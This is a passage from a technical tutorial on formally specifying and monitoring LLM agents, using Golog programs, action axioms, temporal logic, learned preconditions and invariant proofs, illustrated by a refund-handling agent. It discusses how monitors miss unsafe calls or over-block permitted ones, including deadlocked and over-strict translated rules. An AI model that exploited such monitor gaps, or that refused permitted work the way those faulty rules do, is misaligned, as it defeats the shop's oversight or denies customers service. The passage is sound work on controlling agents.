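After the refund of 60 dollars, the refund axiom would permit `refund(17,40)`, but the program allows only one refund, and a call must be permitted by both. If the shop wants to allow refunds in instalments, it can replace `π m. refund(o,m)` with `π m. refund(o,m) ; (π m. refund(o,m))*`.

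The last column covers duties that the agent has yet to carry out, which preconditions can't do. Under `Final`, a run is incomplete if it ends with the payment, so the monitor has an exact statement of what the agent still has to do.

### Room for other people's actions

As written, `handle` doesn't allow for the manager. If `approve(17)` happens between the lookup and the refund, no rule of `Trans` matches it. ConGolog, the concurrent version of Golog, adds `δ1 ‖ δ2`, in which either program may take the next step while the other waits. Two actions never happen at the same instant. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque use this construct to admit actions that come from outside the program:

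```
handle* ‖ (π a. Exo(a)? ; a)*
```

`Exo(a)` is true of `approve(o)` and `revoke(o)`, so the right-hand program accepts any number of these actions at any time. If the manager approves order 17 after the lookup, the left-hand program still has `decide(17) ; notify(17)` left to run, but the refund axiom now lets the agent refund up to 300 dollars.

Interleaving also lets the agent work on several orders at once. A process whose next action isn't possible becomes *blocked*, and the others continue. If the program for order 17 calls for a full refund and the manager hasn't approved it, the agent can work on order 18. ConGolog has a version with priorities, `δ1 ⟩⟩ δ2`, in which δ2 may take a step only when δ1 is finished or blocked. A shop could use it to hold back routine refunds while the agent can still act on a safety complaint. An *interrupt* `⟨φ → δ⟩` runs δ whenever φ is true and no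 process of higher priority can take a step.

Concurrency also motivated the change to tests. In the 2000 version, a test was a separate step, so another process could act between the test and the action after it. For example, in `¬OnHold(17)? ; refund(17,60)`, the fraud team could put the order on hold after the test succeeds, and the refund would still go out unless the refund axiom also requires that the order not be on hold. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) uses tests that take no step, so the interpreter checks the condition and performs the next action as a unit. Every step is then an action, which suits a monitor that observes only actions.

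### One remaining program

Consider these two programs, assuming that all three actions are always possible:

```
(a ; b) | (a ; c)
a ; (b | c)
```

Both programs allow the sequences a, b and a, c, and no others. After a, however, the upper program has become either b or c, depending on which branch it took, while the lower one has become `b | c`. A program is *situation-determined* if the actions performed so far always determine which program remains. Only the lower program has this property.

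The difference hardly matters when an interpreter runs its own program, because the interpreter picks the branch itself. A monitor has to infer the branch from the agent's calls. If the specification is `(get_order(17) ; refund(17,60)) | (get_order(17) ; decline(17))`, the lookup is the same in both branches, and the agent's learned policy may not have selected either one yet. If the monitor assumes the wrong branch, it will block a permitted call. It could instead keep a list of all the programs that might remain, but that list can grow with every call.

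For situation-determined programs, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise replace `Trans` with a function, `next(δ,a,s)`, which returns the one program that remains after action a, or "undefined" if there isn't exactly one. On the badly written specification for order 17, it returns "undefined" for `get_order(17)`, so a monitor built on it would block the first call. Other mistakes have the same effect. "Any number of refunds, then one more" isn't situation-determined, although theipso facto equivalent "one refund, then any number more" is, and both describe one or more refunds. `handle ‖ handle`, meant for two customers at once, also isn't situation-determined, because either copy could have made a given lookup. A separate process for each order number avoids the problem.

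`Trans` and `next` check only one step ahead, so a program can allow a call that leads to a *dead end*, a point from which it can't finish. The 2012 paper therefore distinguishes runs that can still reach a final point from runs that can't, and has a *search* construct that allows only steps from which the program can finish.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus*, a conference paper of 2026, relax the definition with dead ends in mind. They accept several remaining programs as long as all but one are dead ends. That admits programs such as this:

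```
  (get_order(17) ; Approved(17)?  ; refund(17,150))
| (get_order(17) ; ¬Approved(17)? ; decline(17))
```

After the lookup, one of the two tests is false, so only one branch can continue. But the language of the 2026 paper has no concurrency. If a manager can approve order 17 a minute after the lookup, a monitor that has discarded the refund branch is wrong. The program `get_order(17) ; if Approved(17) then refund(17,150) else decline(17)` is safer because the monitor doesn't choose a branch until the agent's next call.

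### Which rules a program can express

The 2026 paper also covers the *propositional* case, where there are finitely many actions and every fluent is a plain true-or-false fact. A *trace* here lists, step by step, the action performed and the fluents then true. De Giacomo and his co-authors prove that situation-determined Golog programs with tail recursion describe exactly the *regular languages* of finite traces, which are the sets of traces that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces, a temporal logic whose formulas contain regular expressions, has exactly the same expressive power. Their proof uses a version of situation-determinacy that software can check from the program's text, without the action theory.

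*Tail recursion* means that a procedure may call another only as its last step, so there are never unfinished procedures to go back to. Each procedure name can then play the part of one state of the machine. With a single order and a fixed refund amount, the shop's procedure becomes:

```
Open    :  nil | get_order ; Decide
Decide  :  refund ; Notify | decline ; Notify
Notify  :  send_email ; Open
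```

In the general construction, a test of the fluents follows each action, and the machine's accepting states have `nil` as an extra branch, as `Open` does here. Conversely, each program construct has a counterpart in regular expressions. Without procedures, situation-determined programs can describe only some regular languages. They can't, for instance, describe the sequences of a's and b's whose second-to-last letter is a.

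The propositional restriction still allows choices and quantities that range over finitely many values. With finitely many objects, `π x. δ` is shorthand for a branch with one option per object, so choosing a whole-dollar refund on order 17 is a branch with 300 options. The running total on that order has 301 possible values, which nine true-or-false fluents can record.

These programs cannot express rules that require unbounded counting. Suppose the shop lets the agent send a customer at most as many messages as the customer has sent. A machine with twenty states must reach the same state after two different numbers of customer messages between zero and twenty, so it will permit the same replies in both cases, although the rule sets different limits. Full recursion, which Golog normally allows, could track the counts with an unbounded stack of unfinished procedure calls, and the 2026 paper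 excludes it for that reason. In practice, a specification can add a numeric fluent for customer messages minus agent messages, with its own successor-state axiom, and allow the agent to send a message only when the fluent is above zero. The rule is then easy to state, but the theory is no longer propositional, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also covers only runs that end, so a rule for a service that never shuts down must apply to each session separately.

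### Programs and temporal formulas

Much recent work on language-model agents writes rules about sequence in *linear temporal logic* instead. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, do so for a travel-booking agent that has to check the distance before it books anything. Their style carries over to the refund agent. Writing `A W B` for "A holds until B happens, and throughout if B never happens", `G` for "from now on, always", `F` for "at some point", and `N` for "from the next step, if there is one", the procedure for order 17 takes six formulas:

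```
¬(refund ∨ decline) W get_order
¬send_email W (refund ∨ decline)
G( get_order → N G ¬get_order )
G( (refund ∨ decline) → N G ¬(refund ∨ decline) )
G( send_email → N G ¬send_email )
F send_email
```

If the agent has only its four tools, the six formulas allow exactly the sequences that the program allows on that order. Baier and colleagues argue that programs are the more natural way to constrain the sequence of actions, because programs are about actions, while temporal formulas are typically about the states that a run passes through. That seems right for this procedure, since a reader can follow the program from left to right but has to combine all six formulas to see that only two kinds of run are allowed.

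Rules that stand alone are easier to express as formulas. The fifth formula by itself expresses "No more than one email about order 17, whatever else happens". The equivalent program is `other* ; (nil | notify(17) ; other*)`, where `other` means any action except an email about order 17. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise define an operator `&` that allows an action only if two programs both allow it, so a developer can add such a program to `handle` much as one adds a formula to a list. They concede that a declarative notation, such as temporal logic or business rules, is preferable in some applications.

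A reviewer has to look for missing paths in a program and missing formulas in a list, because a program forbids whatever it doesn't mention and a list of formulas allows it. When the shop adds the tool `exchange(o)`, `handle` blocks it until somebody writes it in, while the six formulas allow it until somebody writes a seventh. A missing path lowers safe success, and customers will complain about it, but a missing formula may go unnoticed until money is lost. This favours programs for payments, though they also block harmless calls, such as a second look at order 17 before the email. Deleting the third line of the formulas would permit that call.

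People often make mistakes when reading and writing temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had seen the logic before. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47 per cent wrong and the researchers 28 per cent. When translating formulas into English, the students got about 23 per cent wrong and the researchers 15 per cent. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without the outer `G`, the fifth formula above restricts emails only if the first action is an email. The first action is never an email, so the agent could send any number. Many students also read the operator "until" as if it were `W`, although "until" requires the awaited event to happen. Someone who makes this mistake might write the first rule with "until", and an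 agent that correctly leaves order 17 alone would then break the rule.

*STL* (2023) reports that people again found temporal-logic specifications hard to interpret in tests, and that experts overestimated how easy they are. Neither study tested programs, so neither is evidence that a reviewer would do better with Golog. Golog programs can also contain mistakes that are easy to miss. If a developer closes the bracket after `decide(o)` and writes `π o. notify(o)` as a separate last step, the agent may refund order 17 and send the message to the customer of order 18, even though every action satisfies its precondition.

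The two notations also differ in how they treat amounts and records. Plain temporal logic can't express a numeric range, so Anand and colleagues keep a second set of constraints for the arguments of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a rule language, Agent-C, whose rules can also refer to the state of a tool and the outputs of earlier calls. They can't refer to later calls, so they can't require the agent to send an email later. In Golog, the action theory handles amounts and records, and the program handles the order of actions.

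A shop can use a program for the procedure and formulas for the rules that apply across its steps. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) combines the two, with a Golog program that specifies what the agent may do and a separate temporal formula that the program's runs must satisfy. The reviewer then reads a short program and a few independent formulas, but must also check that they don't conflict. If the fraud team adds a formula that forbids emails about orders under investigation, and `handle` requires an email before it can stop, the agent can refund such an order and then have no permitted way to finish.

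## Obtaining the axioms and testing whether they are right

The refund axioms came from two English sentences and a developer's judgement about details such as negative amounts. A real shop has dozens of rules, some written in a policy manual and some known only to its staff. Its axioms can come from experts who write them by hand, a hazard analysis of the tools, a language model's translation of the manual, or records of past runs. Each source is prone to different errors.

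### Experts and hazard analysis

An expert can ask the manager what a rule means before writing it down. Experts' usual errors are omissions, such as the forgotten running total, and rules that go out of date. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert rules stay fixed while developers update the model, add tools and rewrite prompts. Rules that fitted at launch start to block harmless calls or miss new hazards. Experts also tend to overlook combinations of actions. Reading a stored password and calling an outside service may each be routine, but an agent that does both in that order could leak the password.

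Hazard analysis is a systematic search for such cases. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method used in aviation. The analyst lists everyone the agent can affect, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. Failing to protect any of these values is a possible loss. The analyst then works out which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to prevent, and writes a requirement for each of those.

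Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. Every tool worked correctly and nobody attacked the system. An analyst who starts from "the user values privacy" can find this problem before any email goes out, and can then require that notification emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it. Doshi and colleagues refine this requirement into rules that software can check: an event's details are private from anyone not attending it, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient.

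For the refund shop, the same steps produce a privacy rule that isn't in either of the shop's two sentences. Customers value privacy, and `send_email(17,x)` could violate it if `x` includes the address from order 18.

The method depends on the analyst thinking of each possible loss, and a specification can omit part of the requirement it is derived from. For example, the calendar specification forbids the agent from putting the title of the medical appointment in the email to the colleague. But if the user mentions the medical reason in the chat, the specification allows the agent to include it in the email because it isn't an event detail, even though the requirement forbids this.

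### Translating the policy manual

A language model can draft axioms from a manual much faster than an expert can, but the axioms may be wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. They report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL were semantically correct, meaning that they described the right problem as well as being valid syntax. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard input language for planning software. A domain file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, much as an action theory does, and a problem file gives the initial state and the goal.

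The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, scored 34.2 per cent after fine-tuning. Both models wrote only the problem file. Zuo and colleagues supplied the domain file, which contains the preconditions and effects, so the scores don't measure errors in those, although Dantas and colleagues cite them as a warning about such errors. Many of the models' errors came from adding object types to domains that have none, and scores rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would write the refund axiom.

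In the same study, a planner could solve 94.4 per cent of GPT-4o's files, but most of those files described the wrong problem. For example, if a model writes order 18 in the goal instead of order 17, the file is still valid and solvable.

Newer systems do much better, though on different tests. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent, but this test again covered goals rather than axioms.

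Liu, Kong and colleagues tested preconditions and effects directly in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026). Their system has a language model write each action, checks the action for errors, and then runs planners on the complete domain. With DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5-mini, it recovered an average of 98 to 99 per cent of the true preconditions and 97 per cent of the true effects across ten standard domains. The input was cleaner than a policy manual, because a language model had written the descriptions from the correct PDDL files and people had checked them. On the hardest domain, the version with GPT-5-mini missed about eight of the 109 preconditions and effects, and planners solved only a third of the test problems.

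Liu and colleagues counted the true conditions that the system found, but not the false ones it added. False conditions could make a monitor refuse permitted calls. Their testing is also poor at finding missing preconditions, the more dangerous error, because the system stops revising once a planner finds a plan, and leaving out a precondition makes plans easier to find. If a model omitted `Approved` from the refund axiom, a planner could find a two-step plan to refund 150 dollars on order 17, and the system would stop revising without detecting the mistake.

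*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by running each plan in a separate simulator that has the correct rules. The system wrote both files from plain descriptions, and its plans worked for 89.6 per cent of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3 per cent for adapted versions of earlier methods. But a working plan tests only one sequence of actions, and a monitor must also correctly judge sequences that no planner would choose. Laule and colleagues do not claim that their generated files are equivalent to the correct ones.

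A shop's action theory also deliberately omits detail, since one `refund(o,m)` may stand for several messages to a payment processor. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* tested whether GPT-4o could produce such simplifications. The model made almost no errors when dropping a parameter, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when merging alternative actions or replacing a sequence, such as entering a username and then a password, with a single `login`. It also simplified actions better than the fluents that go with them. This is worrying for permissions, because a sensible `refund` action is of little use if the fluent recording approval is missing. A plan validator and human experts checked the results, but the study didn't formally verify that the simplified domains matched the detailed ones.

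Translating business rules produces further errors. *NOMOS* uses a language model to translate the airline and retail policies of a customer-service benchmark. For each tool, the model selects conditions from a fixed list. Structural defects occurred in 37 per cent of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13 per cent of the 53 for the retailer. The model processed each policy five times, so one misread clause can count more than once.

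The worst defect was a deadlock. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start, and the model turned this into a rule blocking every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. In the refund shop, "look up the order before doing anything with it" could become:

```
Poss(get_order(o), s) ≡ Read(o,s)
```

`Read` starts out false and only `get_order` can make it true, so the agent could never look up or refund anything. *NOMOS* finds such cases by comparing each rule with a table of the tools that can satisfy its condition. But it examines rules one at a time, so two rules that block each other can both pass.

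The model also turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule against requesting payment while a bill is overdue. This prohibited what the policy allows, but structural checks could not catch the error because the rule had valid syntax and named a real tool. Replaying recorded runs exposed it, because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Rules extracted by larger models need these checks too. One rule that a frontier model extracted from the airline policy would have refused every call.

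Some systems restrict what the model writes. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model fills in a small template and a compiler produces the rules. This prevents malformed output, but the model can still put the wrong condition in the template. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026), a language model drafts rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions, and revises them in response to a critic. On a medical benchmark, the rules covered substantially more of the source text than earlier hand-coded ones. A rule can cover a clause and still get it wrong, but wider coverage is useful for long manuals, where human authors are likely to leave things out.

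### Learning from successful runs

Past runs can show that something is not a precondition. If the shop has refunded an undamaged item, damage can't be required for a refund. Juba, Stern and colleagues developed this idea into *safe action-model learning*. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) set out the basic method. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extended it to actions with parameters, so that refunds on different orders count as evidence about the same action.

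The method starts by treating everything that held before the first successful use of an action as a precondition. It drops a condition only when the action later succeeds without it. Suppose the shop has an action `big_refund(o)`, which pays back 150 dollars, and leave the price limit aside. The log contains three successful uses, on different orders:

| Run | What held before the refund | Preconditions kept so far |
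|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Read`, `Approved`, `Damaged`, `ByCard`, `¬Refunded` | all five |
| 2 | `Read`, `Approved`, `Damaged`, `¬ByCard`, `¬Refunded` | `Read`, `Approved`, `Damaged`, `¬Refunded` |
| 3 | `Read`, `Approved`, `¬Damaged`, `ByCard`, `¬Refunded` | `Read`, `Approved`, `¬Refunded` |

The method drops `ByCard` because the second customer didn't pay by card, and `Damaged` because the third item wasn't damaged. To find effects, it lists every fact that changed during a recorded use. Here, only `Refunded` changed, going from false to true each time.

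If the true preconditions are only `Read` and `Approved`, the learned model is too strict, because it blocks a second large refund on the same order. One successful run that includes such a refund would correct this. Until then, the model blocks some safe plans that would succeed, but it never allows a plan that would fail.

Every true precondition of an action held before each of its successful uses, so the method can't have dropped any of them. The learned preconditions therefore include all the true ones, and the first action of any plan that is valid in the learned model is possible in reality.

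For the argument to hold beyond the first action, the learned model must also predict the next state correctly. Suppose the action makes some fact true. If that fact was false before at least one recorded use, the change appears in the record and the model includes the effect. If it was true before every recorded use, the model includes it as a precondition, so it is already true when the action is taken and the missing effect makes no difference. The same reasoning covers facts that the action makes false. The model also contains no invented effects, since it lists only changes that took place. The predicted state is therefore the real one, and the same argument applies to each later action in the plan.

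*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* shows that, in theory, the number of runs needed to solve a given problem with high probability grows only linearly with the potential size of the action model.

The proof requires a log without errors. If an employee once bypassed the monitor and paid out 150 dollars without approval, the log shows a successful use with `Approved` false. The method then drops `Approved`, and later approved refunds can't restore it. When learning permissions, a call must therefore count as "successful" only if the shop allowed it, even if the payment system carried it out.

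The method also requires every relevant fact to be observed. If a manager approved a refund by telephone and the database didn't record it, the result would be the same as with the employee's unapproved refund. Effects must also be deterministic. If the payment processor sometimes rejects a refund, the learned effect is sometimes wrong, and the rest of the plan may fail. The 2021 paper leaves partial observation and random outcomes to future work.

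In its basic form, the method also assumes that a precondition is a list of facts that must all hold, but the shop requires approval only when the total goes over 100 dollars. If the log records all refunds as one action, a single unapproved refund of 60 dollars removes `Approved` from the learned precondition, and the model then allows a refund of 150 dollars without approval. The developer can prevent this by treating small and large refunds as separate actions, or by giving the method the combined fact "the new total is at most 100 dollars or approval is in force", but either fix requires already knowing the limit.

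### Revising rules from labelled runs

AutoSpec starts from existing expert rules and revises them using runs that users have labelled safe or unsafe, for instance by approving or rejecting calls that the agent asks about. It applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the safe runs that the rules flag and the unsafe runs that they miss. A logic-learning program then searches a set of predicates, which are ready-made yes-or-no tests on an event, for those that separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. AutoSpec builds possible edits from these predicates, scores each edit on all the labelled runs, and keeps the best one if it improves the score. It repeats this until no edit helps.

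For example, a rule against destructive file commands also blocks harmless clean-ups. If the wrongly flagged runs mostly involve temporary files, AutoSpec can add an exception for those files. The revised rule is still short and readable.

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 runs of code-writing agents and of agents acting in physical environments. They measured the rules by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed unsafe runs and false alarms. After four or five rounds of edits, the rules scored 0.98 for the code-writing agents and 0.93 for the agents in physical environments.

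An edit can use only the predicates in the library, which held between 16 and 24 for each area. If the shop's library has no test for the running total, no edit can produce the 100-dollar rule. F1 also gives a missed unsafe run the same weight as a false alarm, so an edit that lets one bad payment through may raise the score if it also unblocks several good ones. Safe action-model learning never lets an unsafe action through while its assumptions hold, but it needs every label to be correct. For payments, it is sensible to let AutoSpec propose edits and have a person approve any that loosen a rule.

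### An audit before deployment

Whatever the source of the axioms, an audit can begin with the English rules. The developer splits them into numbered clauses with one requirement each, and links every clause to the axiom lines or program steps that implement it. If a clause has no links, the developer has found an omission, unless the clause is something like "be courteous", which should be marked as unenforced. Any line or step that isn't linked to a clause may be an invention, or a reasonable addition such as `Read(o,s)` that somebody should approve. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes software that checks these links in both directions.

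The links show that each clause has a line, but not that the line is correct. For that the developer needs test histories, each consisting of a sequence of actions, a proposed next call and the right answer. Here are some for the refund axioms:

| History | Next call | Right answer | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | `get_order(17)` | allow | lookup requires an earlier lookup |
| `get_order(17)` | `refund(17,100)` | allow | "over 100" written as "100 or more" |
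| `get_order(17)`, `approve(17)` | `refund(17,300)` | allow | full refunds excluded |
| `get_order(17)`, `refund(17,60)`, `refund(17,40)` | `refund(17,10)` | block | running total forgotten |
| `get_order(17)`, `approve(17)`, `revoke(17)` | `refund(17,150)` | block | revocation has no effect |
| `get_order(17)`, `approve(18)` | `refund(17,150)` | block | approval not tied to an order |

The developer should run these tests on the axioms alone. The program `handle` allows only one refund per order, so it would block the call in the fourth row even if the axioms had no running total.

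Histories that the monitor must allow are easy to neglect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports ten machine translations of an airline policy, each revised until it agreed with a language-model judge on every decision in a set of recorded runs. On new tasks, the share of successful trials still ranged from 53 to 100 per cent. Most failures in the final five translations were on one task, where the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The original policy requires a covered reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but the translated rules required one for every cancellation. In the case examined, all three attempted cancellations in the recorded run violated the policy, so a rule that blocked too much still agreed with the judge every time. Each exception or alternative in a policy therefore needs its own test history that the monitor must allow.

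Recorded runs are an easy source of realistic histories, but someone has to confirm which calls should have been permitted, since a run can succeed even if it includes a forbidden call. The recorded facts may also be wrong, which is a separate problem from wrong axioms.

*ToolGuardian* recommends *mutation tests*, in which the developer breaks a rule on purpose and checks that some test then fails. Deleting the price limit from the refund axiom changes none of the answers in the table, so the table needs another row, such as an approved refund of 310 dollars on order 17, which the monitor must block.

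In the last step, a second reader sees the axioms without the English rules and writes down in plain words what they allow. The rules are withheld because someone who has just read the policy tends to see its intended meaning in the formula. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses a language model for this reading and also withholds the source text. However, the same model served as the translator and as the judge of recorded decisions, so a condition it misread the same way in both roles would go unnoticed. A person or model other than the translator should do the second reading and write some of the test histories.

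Sometimes the second reader's account will differ from the policy because the policy's English was unclear. Under the refund axioms, one approval covers every later refund on the order until someone revokes the approval. A manager who approved order 17 expecting a 150-dollar refund may not have meant to let the agent refund all 300 dollars, and only the manager can say which interpretation is right.

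## Proving properties of the specification before deployment

Test histories cover only the sequences of calls that somebody thought of, but the refund axioms permit infinitely many, with different orders, amounts and times at which a manager might step in. Because the axioms are formulas, a developer can try to prove a statement about all these sequences before the agent makes its first call. The proof holds whatever policy the agent has learned, because it covers every call that the monitor would allow.

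### Regression through two refunds

The basic tool is regression, which works backwards from a call. In the earlier example, looking up order 17 led to situation `S1` and refunding 60 dollars led to `S2`, where refunding another 50 dollars would have needed an approval that nobody had given. Regression from that second refund call gives the same answer.

The question is whether `Poss(refund(17,50), S2)` holds. The precondition axiom for `refund` turns it into a question about the fluents in `S2`:

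```
Read(17,S2) ∧ 50 > 0 ∧ total(17,S2) + 50 ≤ 300
  ∧ (total(17,S2) + 50 > 100 → Approved(17,S2))
```

The successor-state axioms now remove the refund of 60 dollars. It added 60 to the total and changed neither `Read` nor `Approved`, so the formula is equivalent to one about `S1`:

```
Read(17,S1) ∧ total(17,S1) + 110 ≤ 300
  ∧ (total(17,S1) + 110 > 100 → Approved(17,S1))
```

The lookup made `Read(17,S1)` true and changed nothing else, which leaves a formula about the initial situation:

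```
total(17,S0) + 110 ≤ 300
  ∧ (total(17,S0) + 110 > 100 → Approved(17,S0))
```

The initial total is 0 and there is no initial approval. The price condition therefore holds, but the approval condition fails, so the agent may not refund the 50 dollars. The last formula produced by working backwards also describes the starting points from which the call would be possible, namely those with an approval already in force and at most 190 dollars already refunded.

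*Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs* (Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2014) states the general result for its version of the situation calculus. A statement about what holds after a finite sequence of actions follows from the whole action theory exactly when its regression follows from the initial description alone. After regression, there are no actions or later situations left to reason about.

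The refund amounts can be variables. After refunds of `m1` and `m2` dollars, "the total on order 17 is at most 300" regresses to `total(17,S0) + m1 + m2 ≤ 300`, which covers every pair of amounts. But each number of refunds requires a separate calculation.

### Induction over permitted actions

To cover sequences of every length, the developer proves an invariant by induction. Writing `Inv(s)` for the statement, the proof has two parts:

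```
Inv(S0)
Inv(s) ∧ Poss(a,s) → Inv(do(a,s))     for every a and s
```

If the statement holds at the start and no permitted action can make it false, it holds in every situation that permitted actions can reach. This follows from the general axioms of the situation calculus, which allow only `S0` and the situations that actions lead to from it. Regression through one action removes `do(a,s)` from the lower formula, so the shop's six actions give six checks, each about a single arbitrary situation.

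To prove that refunds never exceed the price, `total(o,s) ≤ paid(o)`, the developer has to show that `0 ≤ paid(o)` in the initial situation. This proof fails because the initial description gives a price only for order 17, so the theory doesn't rule out a negative price on order 18. Adding `∀o paid(o) ≥ 0` fixes this, provided that the shop's database has no orders with negative prices, such as credit notes stored as orders.

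Lookups, emails, refusals, approvals, revocations and refunds on other orders all leave `total(o,s)` unchanged. For `refund(o,m)`, the developer must show `total(o,s) + m ≤ paid(o)`, which is already a condition in the refund axiom. The statement therefore holds whatever the agent requests or managers do.

### Two ways for the approval rule to fail

"Refunds over 100 dollars imply approval" looks just as simple:

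```
total(o,s) > 100 → Approved(o,s)
```

Suppose first that the developer forgot the running total and wrote the approval condition as `m > 100 → Approved(o,s)`, which limits each call separately. The check for `refund(o,m)` then fails. If the agent has already refunded 100 dollars without approval and requests another 100, the precondition is true, and the statement is true before the call but false afterwards.

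A failed check isn't yet a counterexample, because permitted actions may never reach the situation in question. Regression can settle this by working backwards from the violation. An unapproved total over 100 dollars is one refund away from any unapproved total between 0 and 300, and a total of 0 is one refund away from those. The agent can therefore break the rule after a lookup and two refunds. The costliest case on order 17 is the familiar one of three refunds:

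```
get_order(17), refund(17,100), refund(17,100), refund(17,100)
```

With the correct refund axiom, which limits the cumulative total, that check succeeds. The statement still isn't an invariant:

| Action | What must hold beforehand | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| lookup, email, refusal, or anything on another order | `total(o,s) > 100 → Approved(o,s)` | yes, by assumption |
| `refund(o,m)` | `total(o,s) + m > 100 → Approved(o,s)` | yes, from the refund axiom |
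| `approve(o)` | nothing | yes |
| `revoke(o)` | `total(o,s) ≤ 100` | no |

The last row leads to a history that can occur through permitted actions. The agent looks up order 17, a manager approves it, the agent refunds 150 dollars, and the manager revokes the approval. The order now has 150 dollars refunded and no approval in force. Since the monitor can't block `revoke`, only a ban on all refunds over 100 dollars would make the statement true. The problem is in the statement, which ties a permanent fact about past payments to an approval that a manager can revoke.

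What the shop cares about is the moment of payment. The restated rule compares the situations before and after a permitted action:

```
Executable(do(a,s)) ∧ total(o,do(a,s)) > total(o,s)
  ∧ total(o,do(a,s)) > 100  →  Approved(o,s)
```

`Executable` means that every action in the history was possible when it was performed. The rule is that whenever a permitted action raises an order's refund total to more than 100 dollars, approval is in force just before that action. Only `refund(o,m)` raises the total, and its precondition requires that approval, so the rule holds for every permitted step without induction. A revocation can't violate the rule because it doesn't raise the total. Split refunds still violate it under a per-call limit, because the second refund raises the total to 200 dollars without approval.

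The restated rule also doesn't mention any specific tool. If the shop adds `exchange(o)`, includes it in the axiom for `total` and leaves its precondition as `True`, the proof will fail at `exchange` before any customer finds the gap. But if the shop omits `exchange` from that axiom, the proof will succeed and the real shop will still pay out too much.

Some true statements fail the induction too. An auditor might want to know whether a manager has approved, at some time, every order with more than 100 dollars refunded. This needs a fluent that never lapses:

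```
WasApproved(o, do(a,s)) ≡ a = approve(o) ∨ WasApproved(o,s)
```

The statement `total(o,s) > 100 → WasApproved(o,s)` is true in every situation that permitted actions can reach, but the check for `refund` fails because the precondition requires `Approved(o,s)` and the assumption doesn't connect `Approved` with `WasApproved`. The developer has to strengthen the statement by adding `Approved(o,s) → WasApproved(o,s)`, and then all the checks succeed. Finding the right addition is easy here, but it can be the hardest part of the proof for a large specification.

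### What software can decide

No software can decide, for every specification and every statement about it, whether the statement is true. Claßen and colleagues prove this by translating Turing machines into Golog. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of cells. Fluents record the symbol in each cell, the position of the machine's head and its current state. In a shop's specification, an unlimited supply of order numbers could serve as the cells. Each of the machine's rules becomes an action, and the Golog program repeatedly chooses a rule that applies and the cell to move to. The program can reach a particular state exactly when the machine halts, so deciding whether it can reach that state would mean deciding whether the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every machine.

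Claßen and colleagues use a procedure that sometimes runs forever but gives a correct answer whenever it stops. It represents the program as a graph in which each node is a program that may remain to be executed. To check whether a fact could hold forever, it labels every node with that fact, regresses the labels through the actions on the edges, strengthens each label with the results, and repeats until the labels stop changing.

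Their example is a robot that collects dirty dishes from rooms on request. The labels stop changing after one round and show that a dish that is dirty at the start could stay dirty forever, because the program lets the robot choose its rooms and it may never choose that one. The shop's `handle*` has the same weakness. An agent can obey every refund rule and still never answer the customer with order 17, by always picking somebody else's request.

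The procedure can run forever for two reasons. No method can always determine whether two formulas of first-order logic are equivalent, so the test for a changed label may not finish, and even if it does, the labels may go on changing. Claßen and colleagues prove that three restrictions together guarantee an answer:

| Restriction | The refund specification |
|---|---|
| Formulas use at most two variables, and fluents and actions take at most two arguments apart from the situation | `total` breaks it, because the rules add amounts |
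| An action's effect on a fluent either doesn't depend on other changeable facts (*context-free*) or reaches only objects that the action names (*local-effect*) | `Read` and `Approved` satisfy it; `total` doesn't, because the new total depends on the old one and isn't an argument of `refund` |
| Programs choose values only from finite lists | `π o` and `π m` need lists of orders and amounts |

The restriction on effects is milder than it may look. Locking a door is local because it affects only that door. An explosion that kills everyone nearby isn't local, and neither would be a product recall that approved refunds on every order containing the product. Claßen and colleagues show that dropping any one of the restrictions makes the problem undecidable again.

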